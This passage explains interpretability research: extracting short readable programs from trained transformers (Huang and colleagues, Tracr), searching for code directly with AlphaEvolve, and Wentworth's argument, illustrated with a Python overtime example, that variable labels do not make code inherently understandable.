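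The program for one four-layer network, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, shrank from 16,201,616 lines to three. Those three lines calculate each character's share of the string and output the character with the largest share. The program for a one-layer network trained on the same task shrank from 56 lines to three.

The conversion worked mainly for networks that had learned a general method. Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150.

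| Type of task | Network handled longer inputs | Conversion succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 8 tasks | 8 |
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 3 tasks did not | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 languages | 9 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 3 languages did not | 0 |

A failed conversion might therefore be a sign to a maintainer that a network relies on shortcuts, but five of the networks that generalised also failed to convert.

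The program for brackets nested up to four deep is only a few lines long, but it makes the method clear. It subtracts the share of closing brackets from the share of opening brackets, and allows another opening bracket only if the result is less than four times the share of a marker that occurs once at the start. At any given depth, both sides of this comparison shrink in proportion as the text gets longer, so it still works. OpenAI's sparse model compared an average with a fixed threshold, which is why it made mistakes on long lists.

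A program counts as a success if it agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs. It may therefore disagree on up to one input in ten, which is too often for someone tracing a rare fault. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, but think it might contain small ones. Their program for copying a string works like the induction heads researchers have found in real language models.

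*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) converts in the other direction, compiling readable programs into transformers. Because researchers know which program each transformer contains, they can check whether an interpretability method finds it.

### Searching for code directly

Developers who want a readable program can search for code directly instead of starting with a network. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this with language models. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores each attempt. Language models propose changes, the system runs the new versions, and the best become starting points for further changes. The system also keeps some variety among the programs so the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

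This approach has handled much more valuable tasks than program extraction has. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists data centre scheduling and hardware design among AlphaEvolve's uses, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies it to open problems in mathematics. Outside Google, *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

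The search needs a task that a program can score. Even then, specifying the task may be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A general chatbot has no comparable evaluator, and its knowledge would not fit in a short program. The code that AlphaEvolve produces also doesn't explain the language models that wrote it. If the evaluator rewards only speed, the score doesn't favour code that a maintainer can follow.

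### Is code readable?

All these attempts to produce programs assume that people can understand a program more easily than a network. Wentworth disputes this in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram seems easy to understand, but replacing every label with a random string would not change its calculations. With other labels, it could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's work.

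Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting what is inside a model to things in the world, and a label doesn't do that. A variable called "tree" needs the same checks as a neuron that seems to detect trees. He sees an advantage in networks, because their lack of labels makes it obvious that people don't understand what is inside them.

A short program shows how far the argument goes:

```python
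def f(a, b):
    c = 0
    for d in a:
        if d > b:
            c = c + d - b
    return c
```

Anyone who knows Python can see that this function adds up the amounts by which the numbers in `a` exceed `b`, so `f([9, 7, 10], 8)` returns 1 + 2, or 3. But the numbers might be hours worked each day, with 8 as the limit before overtime, or daily temperatures used to calculate how much cooling a building needs. A maintainer could predict the output for any list and still not know whether this is the function to change when the overtime rules change.

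The reply to Wentworth is that code greatly helps a maintainer understand how parts interact, which is separate from knowing what they stand for. Even without the names, the maintainer can follow each step, test the function at its limits and find everything that calls it. Few people could do that with a network's weights. But even structure can be hard to recognise in code. For example, a faithful translation of the network that learned modular addition would use sine and cosine waves instead of the `%` operator.

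Restoring the names would help with the second, but only if they were right. Suppose `a` were renamed `hours_worked`, but another part of the system filled it with hours spent in the building, including lunch. The code would look fine and the overtime would be wrong. Programmers can at least trace where the values come from, and whoever wrote the program usually chose the name and the source of the data together. A learned variable's name and contents aren't chosen together. In a concept bottleneck, people choose the name but training determines what the score contains, so a score named "bone spurs" can come to include information about a narrow joint.

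A model's size also affects how readable it is. A commenter on Wentworth's post points out that a model with 5 unlabelled parts is easier to understand than one with 5,000, but that a trillion parts would be about as incomprehensible as a quadrillion. Huang and colleagues' three lines are readable partly because there are so few of them, whereas nobody would want to maintain the 16 million lines of code they started with.

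When a language model writes the code, it will probably give variables sensible names, since it learned from code that people wrote, but an evaluator that scores only the code's output doesn't check those names. Before relying on a variable called `temperature`, a maintainer should change only the temperature, then only something that usually varies with it, such as the time of day, and see which change affects the variable.
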